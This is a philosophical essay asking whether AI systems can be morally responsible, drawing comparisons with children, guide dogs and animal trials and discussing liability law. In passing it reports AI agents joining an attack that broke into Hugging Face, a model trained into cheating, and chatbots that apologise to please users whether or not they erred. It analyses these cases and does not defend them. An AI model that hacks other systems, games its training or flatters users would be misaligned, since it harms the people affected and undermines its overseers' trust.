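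The ability to weigh reasons takes longest to mature. In a 2009 study, Steinberg and colleagues tested more than 900 people aged 10 to 30. Skills such as memory and verbal fluency reached adult levels at about 16, but impulse control and resistance to peer influence kept improving for several more years.

On Shoemaker's account, attributability probably comes first in a limited form, because even a baby has cares. Accountability to familiar people seems to follow in the second or third year, although the study of stolen sweets suggests it remains inconsistent for a long time. Answerability comes last, since a child who can say why she grabbed a toy may be unable to weigh that reason against her brother's wish to keep it. Angela Smith would reject this order, because on her view a child has no moral responsibility until her conduct reflects judgments that others could ask her to defend.

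A toddler cares about people but can hardly explain herself. Language models seem to have developed in the opposite order. They can set out the reasons for and against a decision at length, although they may not weigh them reliably, and nobody has shown that they care about anyone. An AI system may still be partly responsible, but a toddler's partial responsibility is a poor model for it.

### Blame that runs ahead of the child

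A mother who tells her three-year-old "You know better than that" when he snatches a toy is blaming him for something he only half knows is wrong. Philosophers call such blame proleptic because it treats an ability as already present in order to bring it about. In *Scaffolding Agency*, Victoria McGeer (2018) argues that resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes help people develop the capacities that make them responsible, and help adults keep them. She contrasts this with two common readings of Strawson. On the first, a community's norms determine who is responsible, as the editors of *Vogue* may determine what is fashionable. On the second, the attitudes detect a feature that already exists, as human eyes detect that something is red. McGeer thinks the capacity is real but needs support from other people's attitudes, which she compares to scaffolding.

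Brandenburg reads McGeer and Anneli Jefferson as holding something like the view that if blame can help a child to become responsible, she is already partly responsible. On their theories, a person is responsible if holding her to norms can cultivate her moral agency, meaning her ability to notice and respond to moral considerations. Children would then be responsible in the same way as adults, though to a lesser degree.

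Brandenburg thinks this would count too many children as responsible. A two-year-old may stop hitting only because he dislikes being told off, and not understand until years later what is wrong with hitting. Being told off has helped to cultivate his moral agency, but few people would say he was responsible at two. McGeer and Jefferson do require that a person already have some moral agency, but Brandenburg finds it unclear how much, or at what age a child has it.

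She therefore describes the way parents treat young children as a "nurturing stance". They hold a child to the expectation that she will take part in learning about right and wrong, and they explain and guide as they go, but they don't hold her responsible for the harm itself. Brandenburg adds that adults blame one another for reasons that don't apply to children. Adults often blame someone to find out where he stands, and may avoid him or warn others about him if he turns out to disagree deeply with them. Nell's father already knows roughly where she stands, and he is not going to avoid her.

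Brandenburg seems right that the usefulness of blame does not establish responsibility. Talking to babies helps them learn to speak, but this doesn't show that they already understand what is said. How blame works is better evidence. If Nell's brother lets go of the cat's tail because a loud "No!" startles him, we learn only that loud noises startle him. If he lets go because his mother tells him that it hurts the cat, and he hates to hurt it, he is responding to the cat's pain, which shows a little regard for the cat. That makes him a little accountable already, even though his mother is also teaching him.

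### Turing's child machine and Rini's intellectual children

The idea of bringing up a machine is as old as the field of AI. In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that instead of writing a program to imitate an adult's mind, engineers might write one that imitated a child's and then educate it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. The teacher would give the machine reward and punishment signals, making it more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward and less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment. Turing pointed out that these signals do not require the machine to have feelings. He said that he had built such a "child machine" and taught it a few things, but that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

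Turing was writing about intelligence and did not claim that his machine would be responsible. His signals work like the loud "No!", and so does much of the training of today's language models. Developers reward the outputs they prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers. The model does not first have to see why the preferred output was better. A user's reproach in conversation is different. If a woman tells a chatbot that its joke about her illness hurt her, and it apologises and drops the subject, its response depends on what she said, which looks more like the boy and the cat. But the chatbot may have learned only that an apology usually follows such a remark, whereas the boy's dislike of hurting the cat shows in many other things he does.

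In *Raising good robots* (2017), Regina Rini compares the moral training of intelligent machines with parenting. She expects these machines to be our "intellectual children", who will start with human norms because people will not allow anything else, but who may later reflect on those norms and reject some, as teenagers do. Rini thinks we should argue with these machines rather than reprogram them, provided they can give intelligible reasons for what they do. A reason is intelligible if we can see why someone might find it morally motivating, even if we disagree. She imagines a robot surgeon treating a feverish pianist who says she would rather die than lose her gangrenous hand. Whatever the surgeon decided, it could explain its choice in terms we understand. If a robot protected sofas as carefully as babies, its explanation might make no sense to us. Rini would let people stop a machine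 by force only to prevent obvious and immediate harm.

Rini's condition is close to answerability, and it is not very demanding. The Hugging Face agents joined the attack partly to help their peers, and most people can see why someone might find that morally motivating. The attack did obvious harm, so Rini could approve of stopping it, but the extra training OpenAI gave its model afterwards is the sort of tinkering she thinks we should avoid. Whether OpenAI did anything wrong depends on whether its model was like a teenager. Rini does not answer that question, because she is writing about future machines and assumes they will be able to reflect on what they are.

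The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel compares robots to children for a different purpose. According to MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015), he argues that people who made conscious robots would owe them special care, as parents do their children. Such duties would not make the robots responsible for anything, just as parents' duties to a newborn do not make the newborn responsible.

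### Does a model grow up?

People expect Nell to become a full member of the moral community, but they don't expect this of a language model. Its developer trains it, freezes its weights, runs thousands of copies and eventually replaces it with a successor, so it is also unclear which of these, if any, is the agent that did a particular thing. On Schapiro's account, adults may overrule Nell only because they are helping her to govern herself. Developers, however, usually overrule a model to make it safer or more useful to other people. Brandenburg points out that parents accept their children unconditionally and do not hold grudges against them. A company that withdraws a badly behaved model and sells a better one does not treat the model this way.

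But Nell's future doesn't explain why she is partly responsible now. A six-year-old with a fatal illness will not live to adulthood. If she pinches her brother, her parents may be gentler with her, but they can still ask her to say sorry and mean it, and she can still be ashamed. She is partly responsible because of what she can already understand and feel. An AI system that will never grow up could therefore be partly responsible too, if it had the same abilities.

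A more serious difficulty is that a frozen model's underlying network doesn't change. *Learning Responsibly*, a dissertation on responsibility and norms, argues that an agent is responsible only if she can learn from being held responsible, and so come to govern herself by norms she currently falls short of. A frozen model can learn in a limited way by correcting itself within a conversation, and some systems keep notes from one conversation to the next. But using complaints about the model to train the next version improves that version, not the model itself.

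That may not be enough to exempt the model. A man whose brain injury prevents him from forming new memories won't remember a reproach tomorrow. If he mocks a waitress's stammer, she may still fittingly resent him, since he can understand what he has done to her while she is telling him. A defender of the dissertation's view could reply that he learns during the conversation, but so does the model. The man differs from the model because he learned over a lifetime to care about other people and still cares about them.

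A child has a life of her own, and moral lessons become part of it. According to PLATO, Schapiro suggested in an earlier paper that children use play to "try on" selves and learn what it is like to speak in their own voices. Nell may play a strict teacher one day and a pirate the next, and she keeps something from each. A chatbot can play the same parts, but it does so at its user's request, and playing them does not usually change its network. Burroughs might look instead to the relationship between user and chatbot, since some people talk to the same chatbot every day and scold and forgive it. Nell, however, is partly responsible to her father because she minds what he thinks of her and remembers what she promised him. A user can be affectionate and patient with a chatbot, but to be responsible to her in this way, the chatbot itself would have to mind what she thinks of it.

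### Is building a robot more like writing a novel?

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects the comparison with children. In a blog post, she objected to an anthropologist's use of the verb "make" for both robots and children. Parents feed, educate and influence a child, but they cannot decide how many limbs she has or what kinds of light she can see. People can decide all of this for a robot, and Bryson claims they can also "perfectly determine a robot's goals and desires". Building a robot is therefore more like writing a novel or building a house than like having a child.

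This is a fair description of a robot that follows rules its engineers wrote, but not of systems that learn. OpenAI did not choose to make its model cheat, but one of its training runs reinforced cheating. Turing foresaw something like this when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. A novelist who says her characters surprised her can still read every line and cut it before the book appears, while a developer can read only a tiny sample of what its model will produce.

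Bryson's view of who is to blame holds up better against this objection than her claim about control. She discusses Jeffry van der Goot, whose Twitter bot randomly generated the words "I seriously want to kill people". He reportedly thought he could not be responsible for something the bot did randomly. Bryson replies that he did not intend to kill anyone but was responsible for making a threat. He had no control over the sentence, so his responsibility must come from having set up a program that could publish such things. The same reasoning applies to a developer whose model has learned something unwelcome.

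But a maker's responsibility does not settle whether the thing it made has any. Bryson's other argument, which is more relevant here, is that children come to understand our feelings and value our culture because they are the same kind of animal as we are. Evolution shaped them to become our equals and replace us. A two-year-old who comforts a crying friend knows from experience what it is to cry. A language model learns from what people have written, so it may pick up much of their culture, but it does not inherit the bodies and needs that the culture grew out of.

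### Sparrow's child soldiers

Robert Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots". He imagined a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, he argued, it would be unfair to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it. Blaming the weapon would be pointless, since nobody could punish a machine that cannot suffer. Child soldiers show that such cases are possible, because they act too independently for their commander to control everything they do but aren't mature enough to bear full responsibility for it. Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths.

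The comparison shows less about the weapon than it may seem to. A child soldier is partly exempt from responsibility because he is young, and often because adults have threatened, drugged or beaten him. He keeps some responsibility because he may still feel pity for the people he shoots and remorse afterwards, and a machine without these feelings would not share it. The weapon resembles him only in being hard to control and hard to blame, and the same is true of a landslide that someone has set off.

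When children fight in wars, courts have still held adults responsible. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under fifteen and using them to fight, without needing to show that he controlled every shot. Similarly, an officer who releases an autonomous weapon he knows is unpredictable could be responsible for taking that risk, though not for intending each death. In 2021 the same court convicted Dominic Ongwen, whom a Ugandan rebel group had abducted as a boy, of crimes he committed as one of its commanders. The judges took his abduction into account when they sentenced him, but he had committed the crimes as an adult who could have acted better. No autonomous weapon has yet developed from a childlike level of responsibility to an adult one.

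### Courts, parents and developers

Children mature gradually, but the law has to pick an age at which they can be held criminally responsible. That age is 10 in England, 12 in Scotland and 14 in Germany. Until 1998, English prosecutors also had to prove that a child under 14 knew his act was seriously wrong. German courts still ask whether each defendant between 14 and 17 was mature enough to see that the act was wrong and to act accordingly. Age is a poor guide for AI systems, since a model released yesterday may be more capable than one that has been in use for years. If a court ever had to decide whether an AI system was responsible, it would need an inquiry more like the German one.

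People also disagree about why the law is lenient to the young. Stephen Morse's *Against the Received Wisdom* (2020) criticises Gideon Yaffe's view that children deserve leniency mainly because they have little say over the criminal law. The usual explanation is that children are on average less capable in ways that matter to responsibility. On Yaffe's view, an AI agent would have a claim to leniency however capable it was, because it cannot vote. On the usual explanation, its claim would depend on its abilities, and it might understand as much as an adult but have no concern for others.

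Parents are seldom fully liable for what their children do. In England, parents do not have to pay for damage merely because their child caused it, though they may have to if they supervised the child carelessly. French law is stricter and can make parents pay even if they did nothing wrong. Criminal cases against parents are rarer. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their 15-year-old son had killed four pupils at his school with a gun they had bought him. He had already received a life sentence, and his parents' guilt did not reduce his own. Showing that a developer is to blame would therefore not by itself prove that its AI system is blameless.

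The law can be lenient with parents because they control so little. They don't choose their child's temperament, can't test how the child would behave in a thousand situations before letting them out of the house, and aren't allowed to keep them in if the results are bad. A developer can choose the training data and the rewards, run the tests, and delay or cancel a release, though it may not foresee everything its model learns. A mother can often truthfully say that she did her best and her son has a mind of his own, but a company that said the same of its model would also have to explain why it released it.

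## What responsibility do trained animals have, and could an AI system have it too?

Unlike Nell, a dog will never outgrow its exemption from blame, yet an adult guide dog may spend years doing skilled work on which a person's life depends. Suppose Frank, who is blind, tells his guide dog Juno to cross a road, and she refuses because an electric car he cannot hear is coming. Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey dangerous commands. Frank says Juno saved his life, and he is grateful to her. His gratitude is fitting only if she stopped partly out of something like good will. Her training does not rule this out, since parents train children to be kind too.

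### Moral subjects and moral agents

Philosophers usually distinguish moral agents, who can be responsible for what they do, from moral patients, whose interests matter whether or not they are responsible for anything. Most count animals as patients only. Mark Rowlands proposed a further category, the moral subject, which he defines in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?* (2012) as someone who is at least sometimes motivated to act by moral considerations. He thinks some animals are moral subjects because they act from emotions such as compassion, but are not responsible for what they do.

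One of Rowlands's examples is a dog that ran into traffic on a Chilean highway and dragged an unconscious dog to safety. Delon (2024) explains in *Letting Animals Off the Hook* that, for Rowlands, an emotion has moral content if it would be misguided unless some moral claim were true. The rescuer's distress would be misguided if there were nothing bad about the other dog's condition. The rescuer does not have to be able to think "this is bad", just as a toddler can be rightly afraid of a cliff without being able to say what would happen if she fell. But a moral agent must understand what it is doing, the likely consequences and how to evaluate them. Although Rowlands accepts that this understanding comes in degrees, he thinks animals have too little of it to be moral agents.

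The traditional objection is that a motive is moral only if its owner can examine it and so control it. Rowlands replies that reflection has the same problem. If the dog's concern does not count because the dog cannot control it, a person's reflections on her own motives would need controlling too, and another layer of reflection would raise the same difficulty. He calls the belief that reflection solves the problem the "fallacy of the miracle-of-the-meta".

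Nomy Arpaly objects for a different reason. She doubts that a dog's mind can keep track of things like friendship or respect for persons, though she does not think that responsible people must reflect on their motives. If a dog cannot keep track of such things, it may act for reasons, but not for moral ones. This objection is convincing about promises and rights but less so about suffering, which an animal might notice and dislike without any idea of what a person is.

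It is also unclear whether animals have emotions such as compassion. In a review of Rowlands's book *Can Animals Be Moral?*, Pierce (2013) complains that Rowlands says little about actual animals and the research on them. That research is suggestive but hard to interpret. In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats learned to open a container to free a trapped cagemate, even when they could have gone straight to some chocolate. Other researchers later argued that the rats may have just wanted company, in which case they were not acting from compassion.

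### Are animals less moral or more responsible than Rowlands says?

Delon thinks Rowlands cannot keep moral subjects and moral agents as far apart as he wants to. Many philosophers hold that people are responsible for acts that show good or ill will, whether or not they reflected on them. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Readers admire him because he responds to Jim as a friend and a person, which is what makes helping him right. If the dog on the highway was also moved by what made the rescue good, it deserves some credit too, so it is more responsible than Rowlands says. If it was not, calling it a moral subject means less than it seems to.

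Rowlands defends the separation with human cases. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England abducted, tortured and killed the toddler James Bulger. Rowlands thinks their motives were plainly evil, although they were too young to be responsible. He also thinks Hitler's motives would be evil in an imaginary world where determinism has abolished responsibility. Delon answers that an English court did hold the boys responsible, and that people judge children's motives partly to educate them, a reason that doesn't apply to animals. He also thinks people may find Hitler's motives immoral in the imaginary world because they still regard him as blameworthy.

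Rowlands could avoid the difficulty by using Watson's distinction between two faces of responsibility. An animal's conduct could reflect well or badly on it, as the cruel man's does on him, without the animal being accountable to anyone. Delon says he began his paper suspicious of such distinctions and ended inclined to accept them, but he still worries that people will not keep to them. People who admire kind elephants may go on to resent wolves. A 2014 study by Jared Piazza and colleagues found that people give less moral standing to animals they see as harmful.

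Writers on animal morality seldom discuss blame. Delon describes an elephant called Grace who tried to help the dying matriarch of another family and became distressed when she failed. If Grace deserves credit, an elephant that walked past out of indifference might deserve some blame. Jennifer Lynn Burgis accepts the credit but not the blame. This position could be defended by arguing that people can deserve praise for doing right even if they could not have done otherwise, but deserve blame only if they could have. Rowlands cannot use this defence because he denies that moral evaluation depends on control.

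### The guilty look and the chatbot's apology

Many owners believe their dogs know when they have done wrong, because the dogs look guilty. In 2009 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested this with 14 pet dogs. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. While the owner was away, Horowitz either gave the dog the treat or removed it. She then told the owner, sometimes falsely, whether the dog had obeyed. Owners scolded dogs they believed had disobeyed and greeted the others warmly, so some dogs were scolded though they hadn't eaten the treat, and others were greeted warmly after eating it.

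Horowitz counted behaviours that owners associate with guilt, such as looking away, flattening the ears and lowering the tail. Dogs that had eaten the treat showed no more of them than dogs that had not. Dogs showed more of them when their owners scolded them, and scolding had the greatest effect on dogs that had obeyed. The sample was small, but Scientific American's *Do Dogs Feel Guilty?* describes a later experiment in which there was no clear difference, before any scolding, between how dogs that had misbehaved and dogs that had not greeted their owners. These results do not prove that dogs cannot feel guilt, but they show that the guilty look is poor evidence of it.

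Chatbots also tend to look sorry when someone is cross with them. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a user who began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that one of its earlier answers had cost him $130. With only the complaint to go on, Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and wanted to help make things right, then asked what the topic had been.

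Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied this on a larger scale. They asked 14 language models 210 questions, then challenged each answer with a scripted complaint, whether or not the answer was right. On factual questions, about 96 percent of the first answers were right, so a user who said "That's completely false" was usually mistaken. The models apologised in 33 percent of all their replies to complaints, with a rate of 22.5 percent after mildly worded complaints and 42.4 percent after strongly worded ones.

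Alnasser and colleagues, like Horowitz, held the conduct fixed and varied the scolding, by making each model defend the same answer against every complaint. The rise in apologies therefore came from the complaints. But the totals include requests for advice, which often have no single right answer, so they don't measure how often the models apologized for errors they hadn't made. A closer copy of Horowitz's experiment would scold the models in the same way for right and wrong answers and compare the apologies.

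A model's apology doesn't even reliably mean that it has changed its position, since the model kept its original claim in 59 percent of the replies that contained an apology. People also say things like "I'm sorry, but the museum is closed on Mondays", usually without admitting a mistake. Magnus and colleagues compare an indiscriminately apologetic chatbot with a person who says sorry only to smooth things over. Such an apology may be polite, but it cannot repair a wrong, because the person would have made it anyway. They allow that a chatbot's apologies could become informative if it apologized more for serious errors and not at all when it had made none.

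The dog's look is uninformative about guilt for the same reason, but it probably does express something. A dog that cowers from its owner's angry voice is probably uneasy, and it may be trying to appease someone it is attached to. The chatbot's apology can be much more specific about what it did wrong. When a user asked Google's Gemini why the surgeon in its story was a man, it apologised for repeating a stereotype and offered to try again, but nothing in the reply shows that it minded.

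### Which senses of responsibility could a dog meet?

On Shoemaker's account, attributability requires cares or commitments. Juno cannot take a stand on what is worthwhile, so she has no commitments. But if she is happy when Frank comes home and frets when he is ill, she cares about him, and what she does out of that care expresses something about her. Watson would disagree, since he thinks judging someone's character presupposes that they can adopt ends of their own. Fischer and Tognazzini similarly say that a vicious dog is not morally vicious, because it cannot intend to hurt anyone or show a lack of moral concern. Delon replies that there is evidence that chimpanzees, orcas and dolphins hurt one another on purpose. On Shoemaker's less demanding account, Frank can fittingly admire Juno for her devotion, though she has much less of a character than he does.

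She is not answerable. She stops at the kerb for a reason, but nothing suggests that she can consider Frank's wish to get to work on time and judge it less important. Baďurová (2024), in *Animals and Artificial Intelligence*, writes that people can call a dog guilty and blameworthy for stealing its owner's sandwich, though she thinks its moral agency is lower than a human's. The dog may well expect a scolding, but to be answerable for taking the sandwich it would have to be capable of understanding that the sandwich belonged to someone else and that this was a reason to leave it.

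Accountability is harder to rule out. In 2012 Deborah Custance and Jennifer Mayer had people pretend to cry in front of 18 pet dogs. The dogs approached and nuzzled a person more when the person cried than when the person hummed or talked, even if the person was a stranger. This may be a simple kind of emotional empathy, although a dog might also approach because people have petted it for doing so. Delon suggests that some animals could show what Shoemaker calls regard, by seeing a companion as in distress and in need of help. But an angry person wants the offender to appreciate what it has done to her, and a dog can do very little of this. So a dog is at most slightly accountable to people.

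Dogs may be more accountable to one another than to people. Dogs often bow to each other when they play, and a dog that has bitten too hard may bow again before the game goes on. Dorna Behdadi argues from dogs' play that they communicate about norms in ways comparable to how people ask for and give acknowledgment, and that taking part in such practices makes them moral agents. Asia Ferrin also thinks that animals may be responsible to members of their own species but not to us. This resembles the idea that children can properly blame one another before adults can properly blame them. AI agents could be accountable to one another in this way only if they minded how other agents treated them, and the messages of the Hugging Face agents are at best weak evidence of that.

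### Animals on trial

Some courts have treated animals as fully responsible. According to *The art of losing* in the European Review of Books, a court in Falaise, Normandy, sentenced a sow to mutilation and hanging in 1386 for killing a child by tearing its face and arms. In 1457 a court in Savigny condemned another sow for killing a boy but released her six piglets because nobody could prove they had taken part. The church dealt with pests such as insects, which it could excommunicate, and the sixteenth-century jurist Barthélemy Chassenée wrote a treatise on how to do it.

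Taken at face value, these trials imply that an animal could break a law and deserve to suffer for it. The release of the piglets suggests that judges distinguished guilty animals from innocent ones. Historians disagree about how literally the courts meant this. A public hanging also removed a dangerous pig and gave a grieving community a solemn response to a child's death, and people could want both without believing that the pig was wicked. In IAI's *Animal Morality*, Rowlands calls such trials silly because animals are not morally responsible for what they do.

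English courts can still order the destruction of a dog that has injured someone. They consider the dog's temperament and past behaviour to decide whether it is a danger to the public, rather than to judge its character, and so take the objective attitude towards it. A regulator could similarly order a company to withdraw an AI system without finding that the system deserved it. European Review of Books suggests that the urge to find someone to blame, which once led people to put pigs on trial, is now directed at robots. A company that deleted a model after a disaster and called this a punishment might satisfy that urge while drawing attention away from the people who released the model.

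### Is a robot like a guide dog?

The philosopher John Sullins used guide dogs to argue that a technology can share in moral credit. In "When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?" (2006), he pointed out that people have bred and trained dogs for human ends, so a domesticated dog is in a sense a technology, yet people praise the guide dog as well as its trainer. Sullins thought that a robot, such as a robot carer, could be a moral agent if it was largely independent of its makers, if people could explain its behaviour only by ascribing good or bad intentions to it, and if it behaved as though it understood a responsibility to others. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, notes that Sullins did not endorse the comparison with dogs outright.

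Balogh accepts that a guide dog shares responsibility with its breeder, trainer and user, but denies that a robot could. Trainers can only shape a nature the dog already has, whereas people create a robot's entire nature. She takes an independent nature to be a sign of agency and free will. But an independent nature is not enough for responsibility, since thistles have one and nobody blames them. Nor does a designed nature rule responsibility out. If geneticists designed a child's temperament in detail, she might still grow up to be kind or cruel, and her friends would not be wrong to thank her for her kindness. Responsibility depends on what the agent can now do and feel.

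Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT, makes a more cautious comparison in *The New Breed* (2021). She thinks people should stop picturing robots as artificial humans and learn from the history of living and working with animals. People have long relied on animals that act by themselves and sometimes do harm nobody foresaw, and societies found ways to hold humans responsible for it. On this view, people shouldn't blame a robot just because it makes its own decisions. Darling therefore uses the comparison mostly to discuss the responsibility of owners, unlike Sullins, who focuses on the dog.

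In "Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals" (2018), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject even the comparison between animal owners and the people behind robots. They agree that the people behind a robot should be liable for its harms, but only because a robot is a manufactured product that is somewhat unpredictable. They argue that an owner can only train an animal, while manufacturers create a robot, understand its circuits completely and write its instructions. Even a robot that learns depends on humans to set it up and train it.

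In his reply, *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), John Danaher doubts that the difference between natural and artificial things matters here, because people have shaped domesticated animals by breeding them over many generations. He also denies that anyone completely understands a modern robot, since large teams assemble it from existing parts and some of its software is opaque. Language models have since proved him right on this point, and they also count against Bryson's claim that people can perfectly determine a robot's goals.

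How much control we can demand of animals' owners depends partly on what we owe to the animals. Danaher recalls that the neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. Owners could presumably fit their dogs with such devices, but the law doesn't require it, and Danaher thinks this is mainly because it would be cruel. If an AI system has no welfare, its developer can't cite cruelty as a reason for failing to control it. If it does have welfare, some ways of controlling it may be wrong, and the developer's position becomes more like a dog owner's.

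### Feeling without reasons, reasons without feeling

Unlike Juno, a robot guide with a language model could answer if Frank asked why it had stopped. It might tell him about the car, explain that his safety mattered more than being on time, and suggest another crossing. Whether these were its real reasons is a separate question. Baďurová quotes ChatGPT saying that it is not a moral agent because it lacks consciousness, values and intentions. No animal could describe what moral agency requires, but ChatGPT's description is not good evidence about ChatGPT itself, because it learned from people's writing how to describe programs like itself.

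Juno gets hungry and tired, can be hurt, and wants to be near Frank, while the robot may lack such states. Some evidence for these states in animals does not depend on words. In a study published in 2000, lame chickens ate more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens did, and the lamer they were, the more of the drug they ate. The chickens cannot have learned this behavior from written descriptions of pain.

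Researchers cannot rule this out with language models. In 2024 Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues had several models play a game for points in which the highest-scoring move came with a stated amount of pain. Some models gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough. This resembles the chickens' behaviour, but the pain was only described in the instructions, and the models had learned from text by people who avoid pain.

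Johnson and Verdicchio are sure that robots do not and never will suffer the way animals do. Danaher objects that they offer little argument for this. He thinks behaviour is our best evidence of feeling in any creature, so a robot that consistently behaved like a sentient animal would deserve the same consideration. His test works better for a robot dog that nobody designed to whimper than for a language model whose training rewards it for sounding human. People therefore still dispute whether language models feel or want anything.

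Dogs and language models have nearly opposite claims to responsibility. A dog has some claim to attributability and perhaps a slight one to accountability, but none to answerability. A language model's best claim is to answerability, because it can state and compare reasons. Evidence that dogs care about people does not support the case for a model's responsibility, and a model's fluency does not make up for the feelings it may lack.

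### Keepers of animals and makers of products

The law can make a person pay for what an animal does without deciding whether the animal was to blame. The Book of Exodus orders the stoning of an ox that gores someone to death, but spares its owner unless he knew that it was in the habit of goring and failed to keep it in. In English law the owner's knowledge still matters, unless the animal belongs to a dangerous species. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of such an animal, for example a tiger, is strictly liable for the harm it does, meaning that he must pay even if he took every care and the animal was good-tempered. In a 1957 case, a circus had to pay after its tame elephant, frightened by a barking dog, knocked down a booth and injured a performer.

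For other species, the keeper is strictly liable only if he knew of a characteristic that made the harm likely, or likely to be severe. The characteristic must be unusual in the species, or usual only at certain times or in certain circumstances. In 2003 the House of Lords held the keepers of some horses liable after the horses panicked one night, broke out of a properly fenced field and ran onto a main road, where a driver hit one. The horses were normal, but the keepers were liable because horses are known to bolt when terrified. Keepers can also be liable for negligence. In 2009 Enrique Schaerer and colleagues proposed extending the negligence rule to robots, so that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine would be liable for supervising it negligently.

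Either kind of strict liability could be a model for AI. Lawmakers might treat systems with advanced hacking skills as a dangerous species, even if a particular system had behaved well so far. Or they might base liability on what the keeper knew. OpenAI, which had warnings about its agents before the attack on Hugging Face, would then resemble the owner in Exodus who knows his ox has gored before.

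The European Union has taken the other route and treats AI systems as products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and includes software. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that results. A court may presume the defect if the case is too technical for the victim to prove fully.

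This answers the manufacturer who says that its robot has a mind of its own, but animals' keepers are liable for some harms that the directive does not cover. Nobody had to show that anything was wrong with the horses that bolted. Under the directive, someone harmed by an AI system that was as safe as people were entitled to expect would get nothing. In most EU countries, a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer whose model did something unprecedented might be tempted to use this defence.

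The break-in at Hugging Face would fall outside the directive because OpenAI was still testing the agents and had not put them on the market, and because only individuals, not companies, can claim under it. Legally, the incident was more like a tiger escaping from a private zoo than a toaster catching fire. Johnson and Verdicchio's approach therefore suits robots that a company sells, but keepers' liability is the better model for systems that do harm while their developer is still testing them.

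The law on dogs is a worse model for the people who buy AI systems. Frank lives with Juno and will soon notice if she starts snapping at strangers, so it is reasonable for his liability to depend on what he knew. If he replaced her with a robot guide, the manufacturer could change its behaviour overnight with a software update, and Frank might learn of the change only when the robot knocked somebody over. The directive makes the manufacturer liable for defects in updates under its control, but a rule copied from the law on dogs could make Frank liable.

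## Does an AI system have a character that its conduct can show?

Frank can admire Juno for her devotion because she cares about him, and Colin's neighbour can despise Colin because he cares about little besides his own comfort. Either response would fit an AI system only if it had cares or commitments that its conduct could express. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, argues that no existing system has any, and that any values machines seem to stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them. He compares disdain for an AI system to the complaint that a car is refusing to start on purpose, which nobody seriously believes. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, remarks that it seems odd to attribute an act to an AI system's character, although he thinks people can hold machines responsible in other ways.

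It may sound less odd now to say that an AI system has a character, since users describe chatbots as kind or smug, and since 2024 Anthropic has published accounts of the character traits, such as curiosity, that it tries to give its Claude models. But people also say that wines and old houses have character, so how people talk doesn't settle whether an AI system has one. Tollon's two claims therefore need separate attention.

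### Do values count if somebody else put them there?

If values had to come from inside an agent to count as its own, nobody would have a character. Juno's character comes from breeders, who chose steady parents, and from trainers. Nell is learning kindness from her parents. Twin studies suggest that callousness is partly inherited, and many violent psychopaths had violent childhoods. JoJo got nearly all his values from his father, the dictator, and people still call him cruel.

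Tollon's point may be that the values designers build into a system remain the designers' own. A thermostat that keeps a house at 20 degrees expresses the householder's preference, and a hiring program that rejects women because its maker told it to shows something about the maker. JoJo, by contrast, will go on being cruel after his father dies, perhaps to people his father would have spared. Juno loves Frank, although the breeder who helped to produce Juno does not. Values have become an agent's own, in at least this sense, when they lead it to do things that the people who instilled them neither intended nor wanted. Language models sometimes behave in this way, so Tollon's point fits the thermostat better than it fits them.

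*Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) gives a stronger version of the argument. Courtenage holds that a responsible agent must control its actions, intend them and know what harm they may do. He argues that machines lack this control because their designers determine the beliefs and desires behind their choices. He compares them to people under covert manipulation, whom we generally excuse.

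Suppose someone secretly drugs and hypnotises a generous woman until she wants to cheat her sister. Her family would rightly say that this isn't like her, because the new desire has overridden what she cares about. A model in its first training has no earlier values to override, so the training is more like inheriting a temperament than being hypnotised. Courtenage's comparison has more force when a developer retrains a finished model. He also allows that a "weak design", meaning a sufficiently abstract one, might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. Language models are plausible candidates, since their developers choose the data, the rewards and some general aims but do not write their beliefs one by one.

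Courtenage writes about moral responsibility in general. Even if he is right that a designed agent deserves no blame, its values could still be its own, just as the cruel man's values are his own despite his upbringing.

### Could the system have done otherwise?

Even if the origin of its values doesn't disqualify an AI system from moral responsibility, its inability to choose otherwise might. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) exclude AI systems from moral responsibility because "they cannot choose not to act as they do". They mark the words for a machine's decisions and actions with an asterisk to distinguish them from a person's. On their account, an act is attributable to an agent only if the agent caused it, was practically able to choose not to do it, and was not ignorant of consequences it could reasonably have foreseen.

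The claim about choice could mean that a system's network and its input fix what it will do, apart from some randomness. The same may be true of human brains, and Strawson's reply to determinism applies. The claim could also mean that the system acts like someone under duress or a compulsion, which is true of some systems and doubtful of others. A compulsive hand-washer goes on washing even when she has good reason to stop. A language model, unlike a thermostat, does respond to such reasons, though unreliably. It will often refuse a request, and may drop a plan when a user points out that it would hurt somebody.

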